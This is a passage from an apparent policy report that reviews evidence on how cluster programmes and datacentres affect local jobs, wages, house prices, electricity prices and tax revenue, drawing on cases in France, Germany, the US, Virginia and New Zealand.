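France's first national cluster programme, Local Productive Systems, began in the late 1990s. It paid for studies, audits and some joint projects by groups of small firms in the same industry and area. *Public support to clusters* (Martin, Mayer and Mayneris, 2010) compared firms that benefited with similar firms that didn't, before and after the programme started. Uyarra and Ramlogan report that total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and equipment) fell by 4% in the sample's 345 supported firms relative to the others, with no significant effect on employment.

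Martin and colleagues found that the government had chosen firms in industries and regions that were already in relative decline, and that the policy failed to reverse that decline. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the programme reduced firms' productivity by 4%. The later competitiveness clusters had the opposite selection problem, because the government picked strong exporters. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the first programme look worse than it was and the second look better.

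The programme also had a budget of only about €3.6 million, or roughly €10,000 for each firm in the sample. Even a well-designed scheme could hardly have changed productivity or employment much with that sum.

The same economists also asked whether larger subsidies would be worthwhile. The usual argument for cluster policy is that clusters end up too small because firms don't fully consider the benefits of being near others in their industry when they choose a location. *Spatial Concentration and Firm-Level Productivity in France*, by Martin, Mayer and Mayneris, tested this with data on individual firms from 1996 to 2004. It found that the benefits were real but modest and very local, and that firms already took them into account quite well, which would leave little for a subsidy to improve. *The Economics of Clusters*, by Duranton, Martin and colleagues (2010), added that some French firms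 cluster too much, and that congestion can cancel out the gains.

### Germany: a contest and its losers

In 1995 Germany's federal government invited regions to compete for biotechnology research money in a contest called BioRegio. The official evaluation found that biotech employment grew by 11.8% a year in the BioRegio regions and 2.4% a year in other biotech regions. But judges had chosen the regions they thought most promising, so some of that gap would probably have appeared without the prize.

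Engel and colleagues, whose work Uyarra and Ramlogan summarise, made a fairer comparison. Using data for 426 German districts, they compared regions that won the contest with regions that entered and lost, which also had enough biotech to apply and wanted the money. During the funding, winners filed relatively more patents and took part in more public research projects. After it ended, Engel and colleagues found no significant effect, apart from some evidence of a lasting increase in collaborative research.

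Bavaria's high-technology programme, which began in 1999 with a budget of €1.45 billion, produced better results. Falck and colleagues compared firms in the target industries with similar firms in other German states and with firms in other Bavarian industries. The programme made firms in the target industries about five percentage points more likely to innovate, while their research spending fell by 19.4%. Falck and colleagues think shared public laboratories let firms innovate more cheaply. The state may also have paid for research the firms would otherwise have funded, in which case part of the benefit was a transfer to them.

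Researchers disagree about the effects of a later federal contest, the Leading-Edge Cluster Competition. Lehmann and Menter (2017) compared 150 labour market regions and found that it raised regional output, but the programme's official evaluators found much smaller effects on firms. Audretsch and colleagues (2019) found that it had harmed firms and industries outside the targeted ones, losses that a study of only the winners would have missed.

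Germany should have clearer answers than it does, since the federal government and all 16 states have run cluster programmes, some for decades. One reason is that evaluators usually report soon after funding ends, when politicians want results but firms have had little time to sell anything new. Programme documents also often set vague or contradictory goals. Collecting data is expensive, so academics mostly reuse what the official evaluators gathered, which rarely covers local firms that didn't take part.

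Some researchers reply that clusters are complex systems in which contacts and trust between firms matter more than anything statistics can measure. They would combine statistics with interviews and case studies. This is a sensible way to find out how a programme works, but a government that has promised jobs should still expect evaluators to count them.

### Gains to neighbouring firms

The best-known evidence that a new plant helps its neighbours is a 2010 study of the United States by the economists Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti. They studied large manufacturing plants for which a trade magazine had reported both the winning county and the runners-up. They compared existing factories in the two groups of counties, which had followed similar productivity trends before the new plant opened. Five years after the opening, total factor productivity was 12% higher at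 existing factories in the winning counties than at those in the runner-up counties. The gain was larger at factories that used similar workers and technology to the new plant. Labour costs also rose, so the factories' owners kept only part of the gain.

Later researchers have been less optimistic. In a 2022 working paper, Carlianne Patrick and Mark Partridge used confidential census data and a different way of choosing comparison counties. They found little evidence that the average heavily subsidised large plant made other plants more productive. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar (2020) found some evidence that winning a large subsidised firm directly added jobs, but no strong evidence that it made the wider local economy grow.

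The 12% is therefore a high estimate that depends heavily on the choice of comparison counties. It also comes from factories, so a forecaster shouldn't apply it to a datacentre, which has far fewer workers.

Studies in Latin America also found evidence of spillovers. *Impact evaluation of cluster development programmes* (Maffioli, Pietrobelli and Stucchi, 2016) reports that a technology cluster programme in Córdoba, Argentina, raised sales, employment and wages at participating firms. Sales at related firms outside the programme rose by 0.9%. In two Brazilian states, a comparison of matched firms from 2002 to 2009 found higher employment and exports among participants, with the effects growing over time, and higher exports among non-participants. The three economists worked for the Inter-American Development Bank and its investment arm, which have an interest in such programmes, but the Brazilian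 results are still a good reason not to assume cluster policy never creates jobs.

### How far programmes moved each return

The table lists the estimates for cluster programmes from evaluations that used a comparison group and covered particular firms or places. The Barcelona and Japanese results also come from Uyarra and Ramlogan's review.

| Programme | Comparison group | Firms, innovation and productivity | Jobs |
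|---|---|---|---|
| Tech City, London | Areas elsewhere in London | 27% more digital technology workplaces; mixed effects on productivity | 44% more in digital technology, but growth began before the programme |
| Local Productive Systems, France | Similar firms without support | Relative decline in productivity continued | No significant effect |
| BioRegio, Germany | Regions that entered and lost | More patents during funding, no significant effect afterwards | Not studied |
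| Bavaria | Other states and other Bavarian industries | Firms about five points more likely to innovate | Not studied |
| Poblenou district, Barcelona | Three other districts | Share of knowledge-based firms up 1.3% to 2.1%, then no further growth | Not studied |
| Industrial Cluster Project, Japan | Small firms outside the clusters | No effect on patents from membership alone | Not studied |
| Brazil (two states) | Matched firms | Higher exports | Higher |

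Cluster programmes haven't reliably delivered any of the three returns that supporters of hosting promise. The most consistent gain is more innovation at participating firms while the funding lasts, and the Bavarian estimate of about five percentage points is a reasonable guide to its size. The extra innovation may eventually lead to jobs or stronger domestic firms, but few studies have followed firms long enough to find out.

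The best starting assumption is that a cluster programme in a rich country adds no jobs beyond those that would have come anyway. The hub scores counted gross jobs, which are much easier to deliver than jobs beyond those a similar place gained, so they don't contradict this assumption even though only one of the seven hubs clearly missed its jobs target. A forecaster who wants a higher figure could use Tech City's 1,167 jobs as an optimistic case, since that figure comes from a capital city with thousands of technology firms and probably includes growth that was already under way.

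A programme with no measurable effect on jobs may still have created some. If it creates 50 jobs in an industry that employs 10,000 people locally, it raises employment by 0.5%, which ordinary fluctuations would hide. A small programme can therefore be worthwhile without anyone being able to show it. But this can't explain the lack of a measurable effect when a government promised thousands of jobs, because an effect that large should be visible.

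The evidence on domestic firms is thin because most evaluations don't separate them from foreign-owned ones. Supported areas can gain firms, as they did in London and Barcelona, but some of those firms only moved from elsewhere in the city. Spillovers to firms outside the programmes varied. These firms did worse under Germany's Leading-Edge Cluster Competition, gained little or nothing in France, and increased their sales by 0.9% in Argentina.

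The largest gap in these evaluations is cost. Few evaluators have worked out what a programme spent per additional job or innovation, or whether the same money would have done more in schools, transport or general research funding. They also do not usually count what competing places lost. Without this information, they cannot rule out that a programme with a proven local effect left the country as a whole no better off.

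## What datacentres have done for the places that host them

Economists can study datacentres in the same way as cluster programmes, by comparing places that got a datacentre with similar places that didn't. In 2026 three teams published such comparisons for American counties, and Hicks has done the same for Texas. Their estimates of the effect on a county's total employment range from zero to about 5%. Much of the difference comes from which counties they used for comparison.

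### An estimate that shrank

*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, May 2026) uses a dataset of about 770 American datacentres to study 93 counties that got their first large one (over 100,000 square feet) between 2008 and 2024. It leaves out northern Virginia and other established hubs. It builds a synthetic comparison for each county, as Nathan did for Tech City, using counties without a large datacentre.

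Six years after the first datacentre opened, private employment was 4% to 5% higher than in comparison counties, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county. Construction employment was 11% higher. Employment in the information sector, which includes software, media, telecoms and datacentres, was 22% higher, and wages rose by about 3%. A simpler method that didn't match counties on past growth put the effect on private employment at 15%. That was an overestimate because the host counties were already growing faster: their employment rose by 13.6% between 2003 and 2007, against 7.8% in other counties.

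Even so, 4,400 is a lot of jobs for buildings that employ so few people. Bahar and Wright put the operating staff of a hyperscale site at 50 to 200, and the median county had two large datacentres. To reach 4,400, even if each employed 200 people, every datacentre job would have had to lead to ten others, four times Moretti's estimate for skilled jobs. The extra construction workers, about 700 in the median county, account for only a small part of the gain. Counties with a single large datacentre also gained more (5.8%) than counties with several (2.5%), the opposite of what one would expect if the datacentres were causing the growth.

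A synthetic county can match a host county's past, but a company chooses a site partly because of how it expects the area to change. It may know that a utility is about to add capacity, or think a nearby city will spread, and either would raise employment with or without a datacentre.

Bahar and Wright have since doubled their dataset to about 1,500 facilities. Their revised analysis, Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, compares places that got a datacentre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it, using 52 cancelled projects. Employment in data processing, the industry that includes datacentres, rose by 56% over the first decade, and employment in telecommunications by 43%. In a typical county, this comes to roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages didn't change, and house prices rose by 2% to 5%.

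The fall from 4,400 jobs to 200 overstates the revision, because the 200 seems to cover only data processing and telecommunications. The closest equivalent in the May paper is about 500 extra information-sector jobs, so the estimate fell by at least 60%. But the effect on total private employment, which produced the 4,400, is no longer among the main findings. Forecasters should no longer use the 4% to 5% estimate.

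Places where a datacentre project was cancelled make a better comparison, because a company had already judged that they had suitable power, fibre and land and a willing local government. For the same reason, researchers compared BioRegio's winners with regions that entered and lost.

The comparison could still be biased in either direction. A company may cancel because the local power supply or economy is getting worse, which would make the counties that kept their datacentres look too good. If companies mostly cancel because residents of prosperous counties object, the counties that kept their datacentres would look too bad. The sample of 52 is also small, and the estimates for individual years are noisy.

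### Texas: a similar number, read as zero

The revised figure is close to one that Hicks had found in Texas. Using quarterly employment data for the state's 254 counties, he estimated that each additional datacentre added 153 jobs in data processing, but the estimate was so uncertain that he treats it as no effect. His estimate for the information sector as a whole was slightly negative.

Hicks thinks jobs at a datacentre replace others nearby. In one of his tests, jobs in computing infrastructure rose when a datacentre opened and stayed higher, but the wider information sector didn't grow. He suspects some of the same people were doing similar work under a new industry code. Nationally, wired telecoms companies have lost 294,000 jobs since 2010, and data processing has gained 256,000.

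This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit well with Bahar and Wright's revised results, which show that telecoms employment rose in places that got datacentres. Hicks also reads too much into a statistically insignificant result. Ordinary fluctuations could hide a real gain of 150 jobs, just as they could hide the effect of a small cluster programme. His results are still good evidence against forecasts of thousands of jobs.

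### Cities and rural counties

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech found larger effects in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (2026), which compared counties before and after their first datacentre with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9% in the first three years and by about 3.5% in the longer term. Wages eventually rose by 5% and the number of business establishments by 4.7%.

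Nearly all of the gain was in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. Elsewhere the gains in jobs and wages were negligible, though Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* mentions a small fall in unemployment. Yue and Zeng attribute the difference to cities already having the contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers that a datacentre needs. In a rural county the operator brings in many specialists, and the site often has fewer than 100 permanent workers.

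In their May paper, Bahar and Wright found the opposite, with gains of 5.6% in "rural" counties and 3.3% in "urban" ones. The difference is within the margin of error. The labels are also misleading, because Bahar and Wright divided their counties at the median, roughly 100,000 private-sector jobs, so many of the "rural" counties were probably part of a metropolitan area.

I find Yue and Zeng's rural result more convincing than their metropolitan one. A 4.1% rise would add 8,200 jobs to a metropolitan county that has 200,000, a figure open to the same doubt as Bahar and Wright's 4,400. Yue and Zeng also compared host counties with counties that had no datacentre, a method that Bahar and Wright have now replaced. Companies tend to build near cities that are doing well, so some of the 4.1% is probably growth that would have happened anyway.

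### Fibre routes and college towns

Another way to deal with this problem is to use an instrument, something that influences where datacentres go but has no other connection with local jobs. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses two, a county's closeness to a junction on the long-distance fibre network and its share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980. It multiplies these by the growth of datacentre revenue in China and in the rest of the world outside the United States. When global demand for computing rises, counties that already had fibre or graduates should get more datacentres, whatever else is happening in them.

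The main estimate by Alvarez and colleagues, from the May version of their paper, is that one unit of exposure to datacentres raised a county's employment by 3.9% between 1995 and 2020. Exposure is the change in the logarithm of the county's cumulative datacentre revenue. In a county that already had datacentres, one unit means that this total grew to about 2.7 times its starting level. Most counties had none in 1995, so the paper uses a variant of the logarithm that allows for zeros. By 2020 the 7.6% of counties with datacentres had an average exposure of about 2.5 units, which implies nearly 10% more employment over 25 years.

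The share of graduates used in the 1980 instrument probably affects jobs in ways other than through datacentres, because cities with many graduates in 1980 also grew over the next 40 years through industries such as finance, medicine and software. Including foreign revenue growth doesn't solve this. Each estimate covers a single period, so foreign growth is the same for every county and all the variation comes from fibre and graduates.

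Alvarez and colleagues also repeated the analysis comparing counties only with others in the same state. The employment effect fell from 3.9% to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from slightly below zero to almost 6%, so the result is consistent with both no effect and the original estimate. The effect on data-processing jobs fell only slightly, from 29% to 25% per unit. The long-run gain in construction disappeared.

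In the newest version, Alvarez and colleagues replace the old instruments with terrain that made long fibre routes cheap to build, together with access points where a datacentre can join the network. They report that the new instrument doesn't predict how counties were doing before the datacentre expansion, which was the right thing to check. The effects on employment, wages and house prices are still positive, and the effect on electricity prices appears later. The 3.9% and 2.6% figures come from the May version, and a forecaster who quotes them should say so.

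### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it measures | Compared with | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | Each additional datacentre in Texas | Texas counties without one | No significant effect on the information sector |
| Yue and Zeng | A county's first datacentre | Similar counties without one | 0.9% within three years, about 3.5% later |
| Bahar and Wright, May | A county's first large datacentre | Synthetic counties | 4% to 5% after about six years |
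| Brookings, revised | A place's first large datacentre | Places with cancelled projects | 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May | Growth in datacentre revenue, 1995–2020 | Counties with less fibre and fewer graduates | 3.9% per unit; 2.6% within states, not significant |

Some of these estimates measure different things. An estimate for a county's first datacentre includes the effects of whatever came afterwards, and 47 of Bahar and Wright's 93 counties went on to have at least two large datacentres. It therefore measures the effect of becoming a datacentre location, while Hicks's figures measure the effect of one more building. A government judging a single project needs something closer to Hicks's measure.

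The length of the study period also affects the results. One of Hicks's tests follows counties for only two years after a datacentre opens, and Yue and Zeng found that most gains came later. Alvarez and colleagues cover 25 years, which is long enough for slow gains to appear but also for many other changes to affect a county.

The choice of comparison group probably affects the estimates most. Bahar and Wright's estimate fell from 15% to 4–5% when they matched counties on past growth. The gain in related industries shrank again when they used cancelled projects as the comparison, though they enlarged the sample at the same time. I would start from 100 to 200 jobs for a typical host county and treat the 3% to 5% estimates as optimistic.

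### Building and running

Datacentres clearly employ a lot of people in construction. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that American construction jobs tied to datacentres have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction generally. The figure in June was 212,000. In November, when total US employment fell by 6,000, specialist contractors working on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs.

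Goldman's figure is an estimate of extra activity, not a count of workers, and it rises even when the workers come from other building work. It is also a national total that depends on companies starting new projects as they finish old ones, whereas the work at any one site stops when the building is done.

Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, shows the usual pattern of heavy investment and few permanent jobs. According to a caption in the magazine *Site Selection*, which published an adapted excerpt from Bahar and Wright, the project cost more than $2.5 billion and had over 1,300 construction workers at its peak. It has created a little over 300 operating jobs, or about one for every $8 million invested.

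The county studies also find that construction gains come early, but they differ on how long the gains last. Hicks estimated that each new datacentre added about 195 jobs at firms that put up non-residential buildings. He found no significant gain for construction as a whole, so some of those jobs may have shifted from other building work. In Alvarez and colleagues' May version, one unit of exposure had about eight times as large an effect on construction jobs for the period to 2005 as for the period to 2020. They warn that this comparison is approximate because the industry categories changed in between.

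In Bahar and Wright's May paper, however, construction employment is still rising six years after a county's first datacentre opens. They suggest that companies build campuses in phases and that other firms follow, much as JLARC found in Virginia. This doesn't explain why construction employment was also 13% higher in counties with only one large datacentre. It seems more likely that those counties were building houses and offices for other reasons.

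### Hyperscale and colocation

Different kinds of datacentre may affect local employment differently. In Bahar and Wright's May paper, information-sector employment rose by 43% in counties that had only hyperscale datacentres, and fell by about 5% (not a significant change) in those that had only colocation ones. The information sector in the hyperscale counties was small, so the gain came to about 290 jobs in the median one. Bahar and Wright say the two kinds differ because a company such as Google or Amazon needs fibre contractors and network specialists near its campus, while the tenants of a colocation site manage their machines from elsewhere.

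The evidence for this explanation has changed with each version. Eight days later, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) found that telecoms employment had risen by similar amounts around both types. Most of the gap came from "other information services", which covers internet publishing and web search. In the revised results, both types raise data-processing employment, but only hyperscale sites raise telecoms employment. In *Site Selection*, Bahar and Wright called the information-sector gain "the least settled of our findings", which seems right to me.

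Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that colocation operators have more than ten times as many workers per square foot as hyperscale operators. A hyperscale campus may still employ more people in total, because it is usually much larger. A government short of land or power might therefore get more permanent jobs from several colocation sites than from one hyperscale campus, but only if there is enough tenant demand to fill them.

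### Pay and house prices

Datacentre technicians may earn good wages without anyone else in the county earning more. Studies disagree about whether datacentres raise average pay. Yue and Zeng found a rise of 5%. Bahar and Wright's May paper found a rise of 3%, for existing workers as well as new ones, but Bahar and Wright have since revised their estimate to zero.

Alvarez and colleagues' May figures support the lower estimates. Total wages reported on tax returns rose by 5.9% per unit of exposure, and the number of returns rose by the same percentage, so the county had more earners but the average earner seems to have been no better paid. Payroll at local employers grew more slowly than employment, which also suggests little or no gain in pay per worker.

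The evidence on house prices is more consistent. Bahar and Wright's revised estimate is a rise of 2% to 5%. Their earlier estimate was 2%, which was not statistically significant. Alvarez and colleagues found a significant rise in every period they studied, and the rise remained when they compared places within the same state. Part of the rise may be due to growth that was already under way and attracted the datacentres.

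If house prices rise and pay doesn't, homeowners gain and people who rent or hope to buy lose. On a house worth $300,000, a rise of 2% to 5% is $6,000 to $15,000. This could easily be the largest effect that most residents notice, but forecasts of the benefits of hosting rarely include it.

### Electricity prices

Many residents expect a datacentre to raise their electricity bills, but economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether it does. Yue and Zeng found that retail prices rose by about 5% after a datacentre opened. They could isolate the effect only in counties where the utility served a small area, so the figure may not apply to places with large utilities.

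Alvarez and colleagues also found an increase in electricity prices, but its size is unclear. They describe their electricity figures as approximate percentage changes, which would make the effect 0.9% per unit of exposure. But that would also mean the average county's price rose by only 3.8% in 25 years, whereas the US average rose from about 6.9 to 10.6 cents a kilowatt-hour. The 3.8 seems to be in cents, which would make the effect 0.9 cents per unit of exposure, or about 8% of the 2020 price.

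Comparing counties only within states reduced the effect by almost 90%, whatever the unit, and it was no longer significant. This suggests that much of the original result came from differences between states. But a utility often spreads its costs over many counties, so a datacentre could raise prices in neighbouring counties as well as its own. A comparison between those counties would then miss the increase.

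*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) avoided this problem by studying whole states, and found that datacentres had lowered prices. It estimated that 10% more datacentre capacity reduced average residential prices by about 0.4%, which would have cut the average customer's rate by 6% between 2019 and 2024. The likely reason is that much of the cost of a power system is fixed, so a large new customer helps to pay for the existing poles, wires and power stations, as long as they have spare capacity.

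Their instrument was the length of interstate highway that the government planned for each state in 1947. Highways may have affected electricity prices in other ways than through datacentres, even after allowing for each state's population and output. The instrument is also a fairly weak predictor of datacentre growth, though they used a test designed for weak instruments. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies fund.

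These results can all be correct. Datacentres may have lowered average prices in states with spare capacity and raised them in small areas where a utility had to build for one customer. Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse their result. Their data end in 2024, and the projects governments are now considering are much larger relative to the remaining spare capacity. Who pays for a grid extension will probably matter more than any of these averages.

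### New firms nearby

Yue and Zeng found more business establishments in counties with datacentres. So did Alvarez and colleagues, whose estimate of about 6% per unit held up in the comparison within states. But an establishment is a workplace, which can be a new local company, a branch of a national contractor or the datacentre itself, and none of the studies separates these.

Bahar and Wright's study of nearby industries comes closest to showing which firms arrive. They used online job adverts to measure hiring around 99 hyperscale datacentres that opened between 2014 and 2024, excluding the hyperscale companies' own adverts. Within five kilometres, adverts from other data-processing and cloud companies rose by 184% relative to areas 25 to 50 kilometres away. Many of these were colocation operators, so the firms that moved closest were largely other datacentre firms.

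Adverts from streaming and media companies rose by 133% at five to ten kilometres from a datacentre but fell by 27% closer in, and adverts from web-search firms rose only beyond ten kilometres. In Bahar and Wright's interpretation, the firms that depend most on a fast connection settle nearest. Each result is based on 11 to 20 datacentres, and with this many combinations of industry and distance, a few large changes are likely to appear by chance.

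The result for software matters more to a government that expects AI start-ups to follow. Adverts from software publishers and technology consultants didn't rise at any distance. Bahar and Wright think software firms stay in cities such as San Francisco and Seattle because the engineers are there. This fits the argument that a start-up can rent computing from anywhere, though an AI company may need much more of it than the software firms of the past decade did.

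### What American counties can't settle

Most of these datacentres predate the AI boom. Alvarez and colleagues' main estimates stop in 2020, and Bahar and Wright's employment data end in 2024, so few sites built for AI had been running long enough to affect the results. An AI campus can use several times as much power as an older datacentre, so its effects on construction and electricity could well be larger, but its permanent staff is unlikely to be proportionally larger.

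County comparisons also can't measure a national gain, because a host county's new workers may have left jobs in other counties. Bahar and Wright's May paper tested for this and found that counties next to hyperscale sites didn't lose jobs. Employment was 1.7% higher across commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. But the average zone had about 780,000 jobs, so 1.7% is around 13,000, far more than a few datacentres could plausibly create. The test probably picked up the same background growth as the main estimate.

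Comparing counties can also understate the benefits of datacentres. If datacentres make computing cheaper for companies everywhere, counties with and without them both gain, and the comparison would not show that gain. Cheaper computing may be the largest national benefit of datacentres, but a country doesn't have to host them to receive it. None of the studies counts new domestic AI companies either.

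There seems to be no comparable study outside the United States. *Modelling the economic impact of cloud for development* (2025) covers Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Turkey, but it simulates how investment in cloud services would affect jobs and industries under assumptions about energy prices, wages and taxes. It doesn't compare places that got datacentres with places that didn't.

A shortage of cases partly explains this. The United States has about 3,000 counties to compare, while Ireland has nearly all its datacentres around Dublin and no similar city to set against it. New Zealand will have the same difficulty if it builds a gigawatt of datacentres at three sites. However, some projects there have been cancelled, including Amazon's campuses in West Auckland, and its statisticians could start tracking those places now for comparison.

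## Taxes, electricity and access to computing

Governments can have good reasons to host datacentres even though they employ few people. Their expensive equipment may bring in a lot of local tax revenue while adding little to the cost of local schools. Because they use electricity day and night, they help to pay for the grid and can give power companies a reason to build new capacity. Domestic firms, universities and public agencies might get cheaper or more secure computing, and local construction and cooling firms might move into more valuable work. Each of these benefits depends on a tax rule or a contract, so forecasts need to take the specific terms into account.

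### What a county can collect

Northern Virginia provides the best evidence for the tax argument. Loudoun County collected $895 million in property tax from datacentres in 2025 and has cut homeowners' tax rate ten years in a row, according to Alex Hubbard of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in a briefing to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026). *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the county expects $1.3 billion this year. *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a summary by the local civic group Loudoun Coalition, attributes 45% of local taxes and 69% of the increase to datacentres.

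The industry lobby group NetChoice estimates in *How are Data Centers Updating Community Infrastructure* (2026) that without datacentres a typical Loudoun homeowner would pay about $5,800 more a year in tax, a rise of 91%. This assumes that the land would otherwise have yielded no tax and that the county would have spent just as much. NetChoice also says the $895 million equals over 95% of the county's "entire operating budget", which can't be right if that budget includes schools. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) puts datacentres' share of tax revenue at almost 40%, which implies a total of about $2.2 billion. Even so, few places have received this much from one industry.

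Loudoun can collect so much because it taxes the computers as well as the buildings. It charges $4.15 a year for every $100 of computer equipment, but only $0.805 for every $100 of land and buildings. Suppose a county with the same rate values servers at 50% of their cost in the first year, ten points less each year after that, and never below 10%. Servers that cost $1 billion then bring in $20.8 million in the first year and $4.2 million in the fifth, an average of $12.5 million a year over the five years. If the owner keeps them for eight years, the average falls to $9.3 million.

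The example helps explain a disagreement about whether the revenue lasts. According to Hubbard's briefing, the tax base renews itself because owners replace servers every three to five years. Marketplace reports that revenue falls as datacentres age, so the county has had to keep approving new ones. Both can be true, depending on how often owners replace their servers, and Virginia's economic development agency has noticed more companies keeping them longer. Loudoun has many datacentres of different ages, which keeps its income steadier, and it has set up a stabilisation fund. A town with one datacentre could lose 80% of its equipment tax revenue before the next replacement.

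Quincy, Washington, with about 8,000 people, is a closer comparison for a small town. Hubbard, citing Microsoft's web page about the town, reports that seven datacentres pay 57% of local taxes, which helped to build a $65 million high school, a hospital and a library. He also warns that extra tax revenue can reduce a town's state aid for schools, because funding formulas treat a larger tax base as a greater ability to pay.

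These figures don't apply to a country that doesn't tax equipment. New Zealand's councils charge rates on land and buildings but not on the servers inside, so computer equipment, the most lucrative part of Loudoun's tax base, would bring an Invercargill council no revenue.

### What the state gave up

Virginia's sales tax exemption for datacentre equipment has cost far more than legislators expected. When they renewed it in 2016, they estimated that it would cost $56.6 million in the 2021 budget year, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a research group that opposes the exemption. By 2025 the cost was about $1.9 billion. The institute calls this 900 times the original estimate, but it is about 34 times the $56.6 million estimate.

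Brookings gives a lower figure for 2025, $1.6 billion. The difference is probably local tax, since the higher figure, from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), includes both state and local revenue. The companies that claimed the exemption added 1,610 jobs that year, so the higher figure works out to $1.2 million of forgone tax per new job.

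The department nevertheless concluded that the exemption pays for itself. It estimated that datacentre investment in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years would bring in $5.35 billion of state and local tax over five-year periods, against $3.23 billion of forgone tax. That comparison attributes all of the investment to the exemption. When the department instead assumed that 90% of the investment wouldn't have come otherwise, it estimated that Virginia gained $1.25 billion.

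The second calculation seems to contain a mistake, and correcting it raises the estimated gain from the exemption. Call the tax that datacentres bring in *T*, the tax the exemption gives up *C*, and the but-for share *b*. With the exemption, governments collect *T*. Without it, they would collect (1 − *b*)(*T* + *C*), because they would have only the datacentres that would have come anyway but could tax their equipment. The gain from the exemption is therefore *bT* − (1 − *b*)*C*. The department also subtracted *C* from *T*, although *T* is already what governments collect with the exemption in place. Without that extra subtraction, a but-for share of 90% gives a gain of about $4.5 billion.

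At a lower but-for share of 30%, the figure in the later Georgia model, Virginia's governments lose about $0.7 billion. They break even at about 38%, but the true break-even share is probably higher, because the department added two overlapping five-year periods and so counted some of the tax paid by existing workers twice. The operators supplied the figures, and nobody checked them.

Datacentres can raise a county's net revenue while reducing the state's. If the state bears four-fifths of the forgone tax, as the two estimates for 2025 suggest, it needs a but-for share of around 60% to break even. Counties need only about 15%, because they collect the property tax. JLARC also estimates that the state gets back about 48 cents for each dollar it gives up.

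The share of investment that would not have happened without tax incentives is probably lowest for the largest companies. Brookings calculates that state incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale datacentres and 62% in counties with colocation datacentres, and argues that power, land and fibre decide where hyperscale companies build. The Commonwealth Institute cites JLARC's finding that five companies received 82% of the exemption's benefit. If these are the big cloud companies, as seems likely, much of the benefit went to the firms that needed it least.

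This year legislators considered ending the exemption but kept it and added a temporary tax of 1.1 cents on every kilowatt-hour that datacentre operators use. The tax runs from July 2026 to June 2028 and has a cap of $600 million a year (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). A datacentre drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million. A legislative committee is due to recommend further changes by 15 December.

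### Profit that leaves through service fees

National governments usually hope for company tax, but companies can move taxable profits abroad much more easily than property. In 2025, for example, Amazon's cloud business in New Zealand, Amazon Web Services New Zealand, took NZ$479.5 million from customers and paid NZ$353.1 million of it, or 73.6%, to other Amazon companies as a service fee, according to Tax Justice Aotearoa's *Big Tech Little Tax* (2026). After wages and other costs, it reported a return of NZ$15.6 million. From 2021 to 2025 it sent about NZ$1.26 billion abroad in such fees and recorded just over NZ$10 million in tax payments.

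Some of these fees are legitimate, because Amazon developed its software and services mostly in other countries and a local subsidiary that sells them should pay for them. Tax Justice Aotearoa, a campaign group, accepts this but doubts that the fees match what unrelated companies would agree to. It points out that the software company SAP sends 34% of its New Zealand revenue abroad in licence fees, while its competitor Oracle sends 65%. *The New Zealand Tax Podcast*, a tax adviser's summary on interest.co.nz, reports the group's estimate that large technology companies sent NZ$11.4 billion of fees abroad in five years and would have owed NZ$634 million if New Zealand had taxed the fees as royalties. The revenue minister said he preferred to wait for an international agreement.

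More importantly for a forecast, Amazon and Microsoft each own a company that runs their New Zealand datacentres. The revenue these companies report is what other companies in the group pay them for a service, not what customers pay for computing. In the accounting years ending in 2025, Microsoft's datacentre company reported revenue of NZ$228 million and Amazon's reported NZ$124 million.

If a foreign owner pays its New Zealand company the NZ$200 million annual cost of running a datacentre plus 5%, the company makes a NZ$10 million profit and pays NZ$2.8 million in tax at the country's 28% rate. The tax is the same whether the owner sells the computing abroad for NZ$300 million or NZ$3 billion. Taxing fees as royalties wouldn't raise more, because a datacentre whose customers are all abroad has no New Zealand sales revenue to send out of the country.

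A forecaster should therefore estimate company tax from the datacentre's local costs and an agreed margin, and ignore the value of the computing. The tax will be higher if a local company owns the building and rents it out, because the profit on the rent stays in the country. A tax on electricity is harder to avoid, since the meter is in the host country. At Virginia's rate, a datacentre drawing a gigawatt all year would pay about US$96 million.

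### Who pays for the grid

PJM runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and 13 American states, including Virginia. Its costs are the usual example of datacentres raising other people's bills. Brookings reports that PJM's power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, with datacentres responsible for nearly two-thirds of the increase. These figures cover capacity, which is what PJM pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, and exclude the electricity itself.

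PJM buys capacity at auction and pays every power station the same price, so a small increase in demand can raise everyone's bills sharply. Suppose customers need 100,000 megawatts and the price is $30 per megawatt per day. They pay $1.1 billion a year. Datacentres then add 5,000 megawatts of demand, supply runs short and the price goes to $270, which is roughly what happened in PJM. The datacentres pay their full share, about $0.5 billion, but everyone else's bill rises from $1.1 billion to $9.9 billion.

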